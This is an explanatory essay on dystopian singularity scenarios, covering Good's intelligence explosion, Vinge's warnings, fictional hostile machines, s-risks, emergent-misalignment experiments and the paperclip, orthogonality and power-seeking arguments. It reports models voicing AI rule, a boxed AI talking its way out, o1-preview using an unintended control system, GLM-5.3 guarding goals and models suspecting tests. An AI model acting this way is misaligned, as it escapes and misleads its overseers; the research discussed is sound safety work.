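# Dystopian outcomes of a technological singularity in fiction and forecasting

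## What a technological singularity is and how it could go badly

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds greater than human drive progress and human affairs as people know them end. In most versions those minds are artificial intelligences (AIs). Some writers expect a paradise to follow. Others expect machines to kill people, rule them, use up their planet or make them unnecessary. These darker ideas are older than the term "singularity". Samuel Butler wrote of machines overtaking people in "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 newspaper piece, and again in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Novelists, mathematicians and risk researchers have since borrowed the idea from each other, though they have not always meant the same thing by it.

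### From an obituary to a NASA symposium

The term "singularity" comes from an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a fellow mathematician and a pioneer of computing, about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their known form. The whole remark is one second-hand sentence, and it does not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. If von Neumann chose the phrase with care, he probably meant that people would lose any ability to tell where things were heading.

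Thinking machines came in with the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. The better-known version is the one that Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave six years later. As a series of steps it runs:

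1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people managed to build the first one, it could build something better than itself. (Good leaves this second half unstated.)
4. The successor is a better designer still, and the step repeats. This is the "intelligence explosion", and it leaves human intelligence far behind.
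5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher David Chalmers opens *The Singularity* with this argument, which he treats as the basic one for a singularity. It depends mostly on step 4, which the definition in step 1 does not guarantee. Each machine might improve on the last by less and less until the gains die out. Yudkowsky (2007), a long-time defender of the argument, compares the process to nuclear fission, in that it runs away only if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, one improvement leads to about ten in all before the chain stops, while at 1.1 the chain keeps growing until it meets physical limits. Good's premises alone don't establish whether the average for real AI research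 is above or below one.

The answer may also depend on which work AI takes over. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates three feedback loops: better AI software, better chip technology and greater chip production. AI will probably automate the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. If software alone cannot sustain an explosion, adding the chip loops still might.

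People often drop the proviso in step 5. Even *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) ends its quotation of the passage just before the proviso. Good found it curious that so few people outside science fiction raised the point.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought Good had left out the worst consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people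 and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the singularity. He argued that each advance in automation gives such a large advantage that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also did not think confining the machine would work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would have ample time to devise "helpful advice" that happens to lead to release. This argument assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on the advice. Vinge expected built-in rules to fail too, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it weaker, and competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

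Vinge wrote that the outcome could be "pretty bad", and that physical extinction was one possibility. He also passed on a remark by Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, that governments with such technology might decide they no longer need citizens. But he dwelt on a stranger fear, that a world of superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as controllers in devices or as lower functions of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very human-like, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. Vinge thought these creatures might be the nearest thing to a human being left.

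### Three meanings

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, in three main groups: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. Yudkowsky uses the same three groups.

Accelerating change is the idea that technology helps people make more technology, so change speeds up. Advocates such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil think the acceleration is regular enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which smarter minds make even smarter ones. It could be abrupt and need not continue any earlier trend. A prediction horizon is a point beyond which people can't foresee what will happen, and they might reach it however fast or slowly change arrives.

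Yudkowsky points out that the mild forms of these claims support each other, but the strong forms contradict each other. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is making a prediction beyond the horizon, where prediction is supposedly impossible. They are also assuming that superhuman engineers would work at a human pace.

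One of the growth models that Sandberg reviews makes the difference between speeding up and running away exact. Let X be the stock of knowledge, growing as

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = gX^{\varphi}$$

where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people find more. With φ = 1 growth is exponential, which is fast but finite at every date. With φ above 1, X reaches infinity in finite time. Take φ = 2 and a starting growth rate of 3 per cent a year. The solution is X = X₀/(1 − 0.03t), and it blows up after about 33 years, by which time the exponential version has grown only 2.7-fold. Almost nobody expects an infinite amount of anything. Sandberg's view is that such a model can still fit current or near-future growth well, even though it must eventually stop applying.

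A sudden break can happen even without acceleration. In another of Sandberg's sketches, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. People notice differences between minds much more easily near their own level than far below it, so the machines seem stuck for a long time and then pass quickly through the narrow human range.

### The opaque wall

Vinge's essay mixes all three meanings, but the one he experienced as a novelist was the horizon. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate from real science, could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but now they saw "an opaque wall across the future" within decades. In practice, a novelist cannot write convincing thoughts for a character vastly cleverer than any novelist.

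Writers have found ways round the difficulty of depicting a singularity. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry lists many, and one of the most common is to use outside witnesses. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), biological technology rapidly remakes humanity while people who are immune to the change look on. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) uses witnesses who stay recognisably human, and Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) gives a large role to a character of low intelligence who is left behind when intelligence rises generally. Other books skip the event. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters pass the crucial period in fields that suspend time, and can only infer what became of everyone else. Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) opens well after its singularity, and David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005) takes place entirely before the takeoff.

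Most of these devices put the reader among people who have not changed. The fiction therefore describes in some detail what a superhuman mind does to the people around it, but explains little about why. It also tends toward dystopia before the author has made any argument for that outcome, because people left behind are likely to experience the singularity as a loss.

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) asked 34 people whether the wall is really opaque. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge answered them, and the discussion then moved to an email list for two weeks in September.

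In one of the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney responded to the common analogy that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects. Insects understand nothing, he wrote, but their instincts amount to a model of the world that lets them cope with people reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice and roaches have thrived alongside humanity. People might predict posthuman behaviour in the same coarse way, and Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution could be of this kind. Where many minds compete, those that fail to secure resources and reproduce will dwindle, whatever they think about. The analogy offers limited comfort, though, because a butterfly's instincts help it avoid nets but not insecticide.

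A similar reply applies to the strongest version of the horizon. In Yudkowsky's wording, nobody can know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing at its level. That is true of the moves, but a spectator who cannot predict any of them can still bet sensibly on who will win.

Vinge partly conceded, saying that by superhuman progress he now meant progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also admitted that he liked to speculate about what lies beyond the singularity, usually after acknowledging that he shouldn't. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted this but disputed the timing, arguing that Vinge expected in a few years what most people would grant over a billion. If faster processors meant faster progress, Hanson argued, the effect should be visible in economic history. But progress sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human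 brains ran at a constant speed, and computers became far faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

Finney answered that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total brainpower to matter. Hanson replied that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy would double every two years or so. That growth, about 40 per cent a year, would be extraordinary by any past standard, but he still wasn't sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. The posts did not settle the question and could not have, because Hanson's historical evidence comes from a period when machines did very little of the thinking. It is only weak evidence about a period in which they do most of it. His point about selection and economics is a better guide to what might happen than to when.

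### Losing control, with or without a takeover

Rough predictions are enough to distinguish the bad outcomes, which can be described with four terms. *Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer steer, correct or stop AI systems, whether or not the systems have seized power. An *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize decisive power over the world against human wishes, is one form of loss of control. *Disempowerment* is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. *Extinction*, the death of every human being, entails disempowerment, but humanity could also be disempowered and survive.

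Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that researchers usually fail to define control before asking whether people can restrain an AI. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook also lacks control over being fed.

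On this account, control has four requirements. People must be able to set and change their goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to absorb whatever disturbances arise, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. And the parts of the system must pull in compatible directions. A failure in any one of these can be enough for people to lose control. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. People have lost control because the court can no longer reliably serve its purpose, even though the judges' goals have not changed and no AI has gained authority over them.

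The drawback of this definition is its breadth. It covers both an overwhelmed court and a conquered species, and Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have been possible for a long time. They partly compensate by insisting that one always specify who has lost control and at what level. The separation seems right, and it fits the remark about governments that no longer need citizens, which could come true without any machine seizing anything.

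A machine's motive also doesn't determine the outcome for humans. In 1959, Good advised giving machines the aim of serving human beings, and the machines in the bottom row of the grid below have such an aim. In the grid, "kept" means that people are alive in the machines' custody or use, and "marginal" means that they are alive and free but have no say in what happens.

| Machines' attitude | Dead | Kept | Marginal |
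| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malice | Machines revolt and exterminate their makers | Machines keep survivors alive in order to punish them | Survivors hide where the machines have not yet looked |
| Indifference | Machines take the matter, energy or land that people need to live | Human-like minds work as components of larger ones, as Vinge feared | Economies and governments run without people and stop providing for them |
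| Care | Machines end human life in order to end human suffering | Guardians keep people safe by removing every dangerous choice | People live in comfort while machines decide everything important |

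## Machines that hate: revolt, revenge and cruelty

Many "hostile" machines in fiction have no particular feelings about people. Strictly, a machine is hostile if it has a goal about human beings that harming them would advance, such as revenge or ridding the world of people for its own sake. Machines with other motives can kill just as many people. A machine acting in self-defence harms people because they might switch it off. A weapon that obeys orders carries out somebody else's hostility. An indifferent machine harms people because they are in the way of an unrelated goal.

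One way to tell a hostile machine from a frightened, obedient or indifferent one is to suppose that people are harmless, own nothing the machine could use, and have no orders to give it. Only the hostile machine would still have a reason to hurt them.

### Where fictional machines get their hatred

The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", are artificial workers made of synthetic flesh. They revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They want to be masters over people, as Radius, one of the more advanced robots, says openly. The play gives two origins for this desire. A scientist at the factory made some robots more human at the request of a woman who hoped they would then hate people less. The robots also learned from history, and one explains near the end that anyone who wants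 to be like people must kill and rule. They count as hostile because their goal is about people, though their decision to spare Alquist suggests that they object to masters more than to humans.

Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, which first appeared in a 1963 story, are automated warships that an alien race built to destroy all life. The war ended long ago, and the machines outlived their makers. They still follow their original order, but they differ from obedient weapons because nobody is left to withdraw it and it has become their own goal. They will wipe out even a harmless colony that has nothing worth taking. Berserkers are therefore hostile without any emotion, and humans are only one of the species they target.

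The supercomputer AM in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is a purer case of hatred. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a computer to run a world war. The American one becomes conscious, absorbs the other two and kills nearly everyone. It keeps five survivors alive to torture them, and has done so for 109 years when the story's main events begin. When Ted, the narrator, finds a way to end the others' lives out of mercy, AM cannot revive them and turns its whole rage on him. Ted thinks AM's hatred comes from confinement, because its makers gave it enormous intelligence but no freedom to move or create. Ellison compared AM to an unloved child.

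Skynet, probably the best-known murderous computer in film, is a doubtful case of machine hatred. In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that an American defence computer came to see all people as a threat, not only those on the other side, and decided to exterminate them. The 1991 sequel adds that its operators had tried to shut it down. Skynet wants to survive, and it kills people because of what they do, or might do, to it. Neither film settles whether it would spare harmless people, since everyone it meets after its nuclear attack is a threat to it.

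The villain of Vinge's own novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) fails the test more clearly. Human researchers exploring an ancient archive wake a superintelligence, the Blight, which takes over whole civilisations and controls their inhabitants to do its work. These inhabitants resemble the human-level components that Vinge described to the NASA symposium a year later. The Blight pursues one group of humans because their ship carries something that could destroy it. It wants to expand and stay safe, and the novel never fully explains why, since the Blight is far older than humanity. Ordinary aliens who blame humans for releasing the Blight commit the most hateful act in the book, the destruction of the human worlds at Sjandra Kei.

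In the three stories where the machines do count as hostile, the hostility goes back to the makers, through servitude, war or both.

### Why would a machine hate anyone?

Critics of such stories usually object that nothing in how an AI is built would make it hate. People evolved to get angry and take revenge because a reputation for retaliating deterred rivals and cheats, but a computer has no such evolutionary history. AM's resentment makes sense only if AM already wanted to move about, and its builders had no reason to give a military computer that desire.

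The objection works well against hatred that appears from nowhere but less well against harm that has a cause. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists two such causes: malevolent or retributive agents who gain control of powerful technology, and AIs that deliberately create suffering. The simplest case is a machine that somebody builds to do harm, as with the Berserkers. A dictator could use such a machine to punish his enemies even if it felt nothing about them.

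Conflict between machines is a less obvious route to cruelty. If machine A wants something that machine B controls, and B cares about human welfare, A can threaten to hurt people unless B gives way. If B refuses, perhaps because giving way would invite more threats, A has to carry out the threat or lose its credibility. If it does, people suffer because B cares about them, though neither machine hates anyone. A machine in such a conflict could come to act as if it had a vengeful temper, for much the same reason that humans developed one.

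The third route is a near miss, where designers almost succeed in making a machine care about people. The machine might have the goal of keeping as many human minds as possible in existence, regardless of how those minds feel. Or its goal might be a correct measure of human welfare with the sign flipped, so that it minimizes welfare. A machine indifferent to people would have no reason to keep them alive in misery, so a project that nearly succeeds might do worse than one that fails completely. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts research on AI designs that lower this risk, or that make destructive conflict less likely, among the more robust ways to help.

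### Less likely than extinction, and worse

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, larger than any in Earth's history. AM's cruelty is extreme, but it would not qualify because it has only five victims. An s-risk doesn't require hostility. The Center on Long-Term Risk also describes future civilisations that don't prioritise reducing needless suffering, much as people today mostly do little about the suffering of wild animals.

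Writers on the subject generally consider deliberate mass cruelty less likely than extinction. Human life depends on conditions that few goals would lead a machine to preserve, so many different goals could end it. Lasting torment needs a goal that requires minds to exist and to suffer, and far fewer goals do. This argument rests on counting possible goals, without data on how often each would arise. Engineers also do not pick goals at random. They aim as close to human values as they can, and a goal that narrowly misses those values could be one that keeps minds in existence and makes them suffer.

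S-risks, however, rank above extinction in badness. Extinction removes everything good in the future but also ends human suffering. An s-risk can remove the good and add suffering without limit, possibly among far more beings than have ever lived. An outcome a hundred times less likely than extinction deserves equal attention only if it is at least a hundred times worse. Whether an s-risk could be that much worse depends on how someone weighs suffering against lost happiness. People who think great happiness could make up for great suffering will count extinction as a larger loss, so they will see a smaller gap between the two.

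### Models that turned hostile after training on bad code

Since 2025, experiments on language models have complicated the claim that nothing in an AI's making could produce hatred. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, got one such result by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned several finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by training them further on a small dataset of 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the dataset labelled the code as insecure or suggested that AI should rule people.

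The team then asked about other things. When asked for philosophical thoughts, a fine-tuned model answered that "AIs should rule the world" and that humans should be slaves. When asked for a wish, it answered, "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me". It suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband give him muffins containing antifreeze. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". GPT-4o trained on the bad code gave clearly misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. A team at Imperial College London produced models that gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or tips for extreme sports.

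These rates overstate hostility in the strict sense. The wish to kill dangerous humans is self-defence, and the muffin answer is terrible advice to one person. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans or promoted anything illegal or unethical, so a suggestion to rob a bank counts. Of its 44 test questions, about three asked for opinions on humans and five concerned power.

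The answers also don't show that the models had a goal, because a machine with a goal would pursue it across situations, and these models gave normal answers most of the time. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that they are "not coherent". Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that many studies of misalignment and deception read too much into model behaviour, because the concepts are vague and the causal tests too few. Still, the experiments weaken the objection, because the models could already produce hostile talk, and a dataset that never mentioned it was enough to elicit it. A system that only chats will do limited harm by occasionally playing a villain, but one that can spend money or run code might do much more, even without a lasting goal.

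### Is there an evil character inside?

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters that the models learn. To predict text written by all sorts of people, a model has to learn to imitate them, including the nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whatever makes bad answers more probable, and imitating a nasty character does that. But the model also takes on that character's other habits, so its answers change on subjects the new data didn't cover. When the team fine-tuned models on correct advice or secure code, the effect did not appear.

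For evidence, they examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. Comparing the activity before and after fine-tuning, they found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made normal GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent, and they traced the features to web texts about villains and domination.

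Others doubt that the change is a switch of character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before any fine-tuning, the team measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the more distant prompts tended to get less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. If the whole character had changed, distance should matter much less. In a comparison on four models, distance predicted how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were (−0.75 on average), but it showed no consistent relation (−0.08) when the original models were told to act evil.

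The character, if there is one, doesn't even describe itself consistently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad data. Of the resulting versions that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. The steering experiments are good evidence that the models contain something like a villain's style that affects what they write, but much weaker evidence that fine-tuning replaces one personality with another.

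The same disagreement extends to how easily developers can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure-code data with about 120 examples of good code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also saw a very fast recovery in the one model they studied, but the recovery largely disappeared once they made the good and bad answers similar in length. A model can also seem fixed when it isn't. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mix of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate was 22.3 per cent when the researchers asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code.

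The broadest comparison so far, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, covers eight open models and thirteen datasets. It scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, and one of them is "anti-human sentiment". For each kind it reports

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. A rise from 10 to 50 per cent gives about 0.44. The average anti-human shift ran from zero in one model to 0.46 in another. But the test items are statements about gaining power, escaping human oversight and knowing better than people, and the score measures how readily a model endorses them. None of this requires a wish to hurt anybody.

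In the same study, models fine-tuned on the insecure code that began this research averaged 0.00 on the original eight questions across the eight models. The two newest models shifted least overall. One, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method reaches only part of its unusual architecture. The other, Gemma-4-31B, shifted by 0.07 on the anti-human statements and by 0.43 on deception, though deception was already common in the models before fine-tuning.

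## Indifferent machines: the argument that they would kill everyone

A machine with no feelings about people could still kill all of them while pursuing another goal. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three camps. This argument belongs to the first, which expects superintelligence to escape human control and cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. The second expects whoever builds superintelligence first to keep control of it and dominate everyone else. The third expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning civilisation.

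The best-known illustration of this argument is a machine that makes paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team could create such a machine by making a mistake in its goal system, and it would then turn the Earth, and later more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Paperclips matter to the example only because they sound harmless and have nothing to do with people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the example famous.

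Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence.
2. Its goals are not the ones its makers intended. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it, and training does not reliably instil them.
3. Most goals reward gathering resources and preventing interference.
4. The machine can overpower humanity.
5. It has no sufficient reason to spare anyone.

If all five hold, the machine takes what people need to live, or removes them as a nuisance, and everyone dies.

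Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the whole argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They believe that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, explains that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares mean it the way someone shouts "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, though they still think extinction is overwhelmingly more likely than survival.

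The book's title begins with "if", so the argument takes the first premise as given. Being confident in the conclusion still requires a lot of confidence in each of the other four. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion has about a 66 per cent chance. For the conclusion to reach 95 per cent, each of the four needs a chance of nearly 99 per cent. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the institute's estimate of the danger at around 95 to 99 per cent and his own at below 25 per cent.

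Frank Lantz, a game designer at New York University, turned the thought experiment into *Universal Paperclips* (2017), a browser game in which the player is the AI. The player starts by making paperclips one click at a time, then sells them to buy machines that make more. Partway through, the player wins people's trust with gifts such as a cure for cancer, then releases a fleet of hypnotic drones. The human economy disappears from the screen, and the player begins using the Earth as raw material. Self-copying probes carry the work into space, where some drift away from the goal and the player has to fight them. The game ends when the player has turned all the matter in the universe into paperclips.

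In Frank Lantz's game Universal Paperclips, a player doesn't have to dislike anyone, only to want the number of paperclips to go up. This illustrates indifference very well. But Lantz wrote the rules so that there is only one way to finish, and the drones simply work, so the game isn't evidence that a real machine would take the same path or complete it.

The game also assumes that the machine has already been built. Yudkowsky and Soares expect somebody to build a real one because AI companies openly aim to, because AI can speed up AI research, and because no law of physics keeps machines below the human level. A sceptic can answer that it could take years to reach superhuman AI, more years for it to spread through the economy, and still more before it outweighs people's initial advantages. The danger might then be a century away, when people may have better methods. Alexander replies that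 it is hard to assign honest probabilities to those delays and still get less than a 5 or 10 per cent chance of the full nightmare within ten years.

### Goals that nobody chose

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a machine can apply that skill to any end. The thesis contradicts what many people feel, that a truly intelligent being would see that paperclips are pointless or that killing is wrong.

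He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Perhaps this is irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, there might be moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, but a machine might plan brilliantly without understanding them.

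This reply works, but it establishes only that a brilliant machine with a worthless goal is possible. Bostrom himself notes that the thesis doesn't address how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. The argument succeeds only if bad goals are likely, and that depends on how people make AI.

Engineers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, not by writing goals into it, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will try to do in a new situation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want, and the model exploits the difference, much as people exploit loopholes in a law. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right and the model behaves perfectly in training,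 but it has learned a different goal that happens to produce the same behaviour there.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. They also invent a chatbot, Mink, whose makers train it to keep users engaged. In the simplest version of the story, as Alexander retells it, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat all day. With one complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the humans. With another, it finds strings of nonsense that trigger its sense of engagement better than any conversation, and spends eternity receiving them. Yudkowsky and Soares think these guesses are, if anything, too tame, because humans ended up at least this far from what evolution selected for.

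One good reason to doubt the comparison is that language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, in which people explain, argue over and act on their values. Developers then train them further on people's judgements of their answers. Nothing comparable guided evolution, and, as Kraus points out, no engineer could pause it, devise a test and change course. A model's goals are therefore not selected at random from every goal a mind could have, and they are probably much closer to human goals than a paperclip maximiser's are.

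They may not lie close enough. A model that predicts human writing well has also learned to imitate villains, as the experiments on bad code showed, and a model can represent exactly what people value without acting on it. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its Claude Mythos 5.2 model as low. But it also reported that the model's outputs expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which makes good behaviour in tests a poorer guide to behaviour outside them.

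Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu criticize the book's method in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one of several critiques that 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* recommends. The problem is that a believer counts a model's bad behavior as confirmation, but can explain good behavior by saying the model is still too weak to act on its real goals or clever enough to hide them. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this difficulty, since they argue that any AI weak enough to test safely differs in kind from one that could kill everyone.

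The complaint is fair about the final claim but not about the premises. One premise implies that good behaviour learned in training tends to break down in unfamiliar situations, which researchers can already test. In one such test, a model gave almost no misaligned answers until it was asked to answer in the format of Python code, which supports the pessimists' view. A long run of increasingly capable models that behaved well in strange settings, with no sign that they suspected a test, should count heavily against it.

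### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

The step from odd goals to dangerous behaviour comes from Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be there "unless explicitly counteracted". In a short talk on the paper, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (published in 2009), the example is a robot that cares only about chess:

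- If somebody turns the robot off, it plays no more chess. So it acts to stay on.
- If somebody gives it a different goal, its future self will work for that goal and chess will suffer. So it guards the goal it has.
- A better algorithm improves every later game. So it tries to improve itself, and treats any barrier that its makers put in the way as one more problem to solve.
- Space, time, matter and energy all help it to play more or better chess. So it acquires them, and it has no built-in concern for whoever had them before.

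Omohundro describes the result as "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The same reasoning applies to goals other than chess. Bostrom's general claim, which he calls instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain sub-goals because these make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can pursue a sub-goal without one, as they do when they file tax returns.

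Even a modest goal can lead a machine to acquire resources without limit. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them and calculates a 99.9 per cent chance that it counted correctly. Another check would raise that to 99.99 per cent. If the machine has no other use for the resources a check requires, it has reason to make that check and every one after it, and to acquire more equipment for further checks. The argument assumes that the machine maximises its chance of success rather than stopping when the chance is high enough.

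In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about part of this. A toy case gives the idea. An agent can let somebody switch it off, which leads to a single final outcome, or stay on and choose among *n* others. Give every outcome a value at random, all from the same distribution. The best of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be any of them, so staying on is the better choice with probability

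$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

In a simple model with three outcomes open to a running machine, 75 per cent of possible goals reward staying on, and with 999 outcomes, 99.9 per cent do. The actual theorems cover much more general cases, but two assumptions limit their use as forecasts. They concern agents that act optimally in a world with finitely many states, and they count possible goals without considering which ones training would produce. Most goals in a mathematical space could reward staying on even if the goals that developers actually instil do not.

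Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) raises a different objection, that the chess robot could never begin to resist being unplugged because a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches. Stopping someone from pulling the plug isn't a move in chess, so the program wouldn't find that option however much computing power it had.

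This is correct for chess programs but much less convincing for systems that act through a general-purpose computer. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model had attempted a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target with an instruction to print out the answer. This did no harm, and getting the answer was the assigned task, but the testers had not offered that route. The model found it because its goal could be met, and its tools could be used, outside the exercise they had in mind.

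A faint form of goal-guarding has also started to appear. The safety lab Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. That is much less alarming than protecting a goal like making paperclips, but the same reasoning would protect a bad goal equally well.

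Perhaps the deeper doubt about this argument is whether real systems will be consistent enough for it to apply. Omohundro argued that they will make themselves consistent. He reasoned that an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste resources driving in circles, so a machine able to rewrite itself will remove such flaws. Bostrom is less sure, since an agent that seldom meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. People manage despite having many inconsistencies. Today's models give different answers to the same question in different formats, and they often look more like collections of habits than maximisers.

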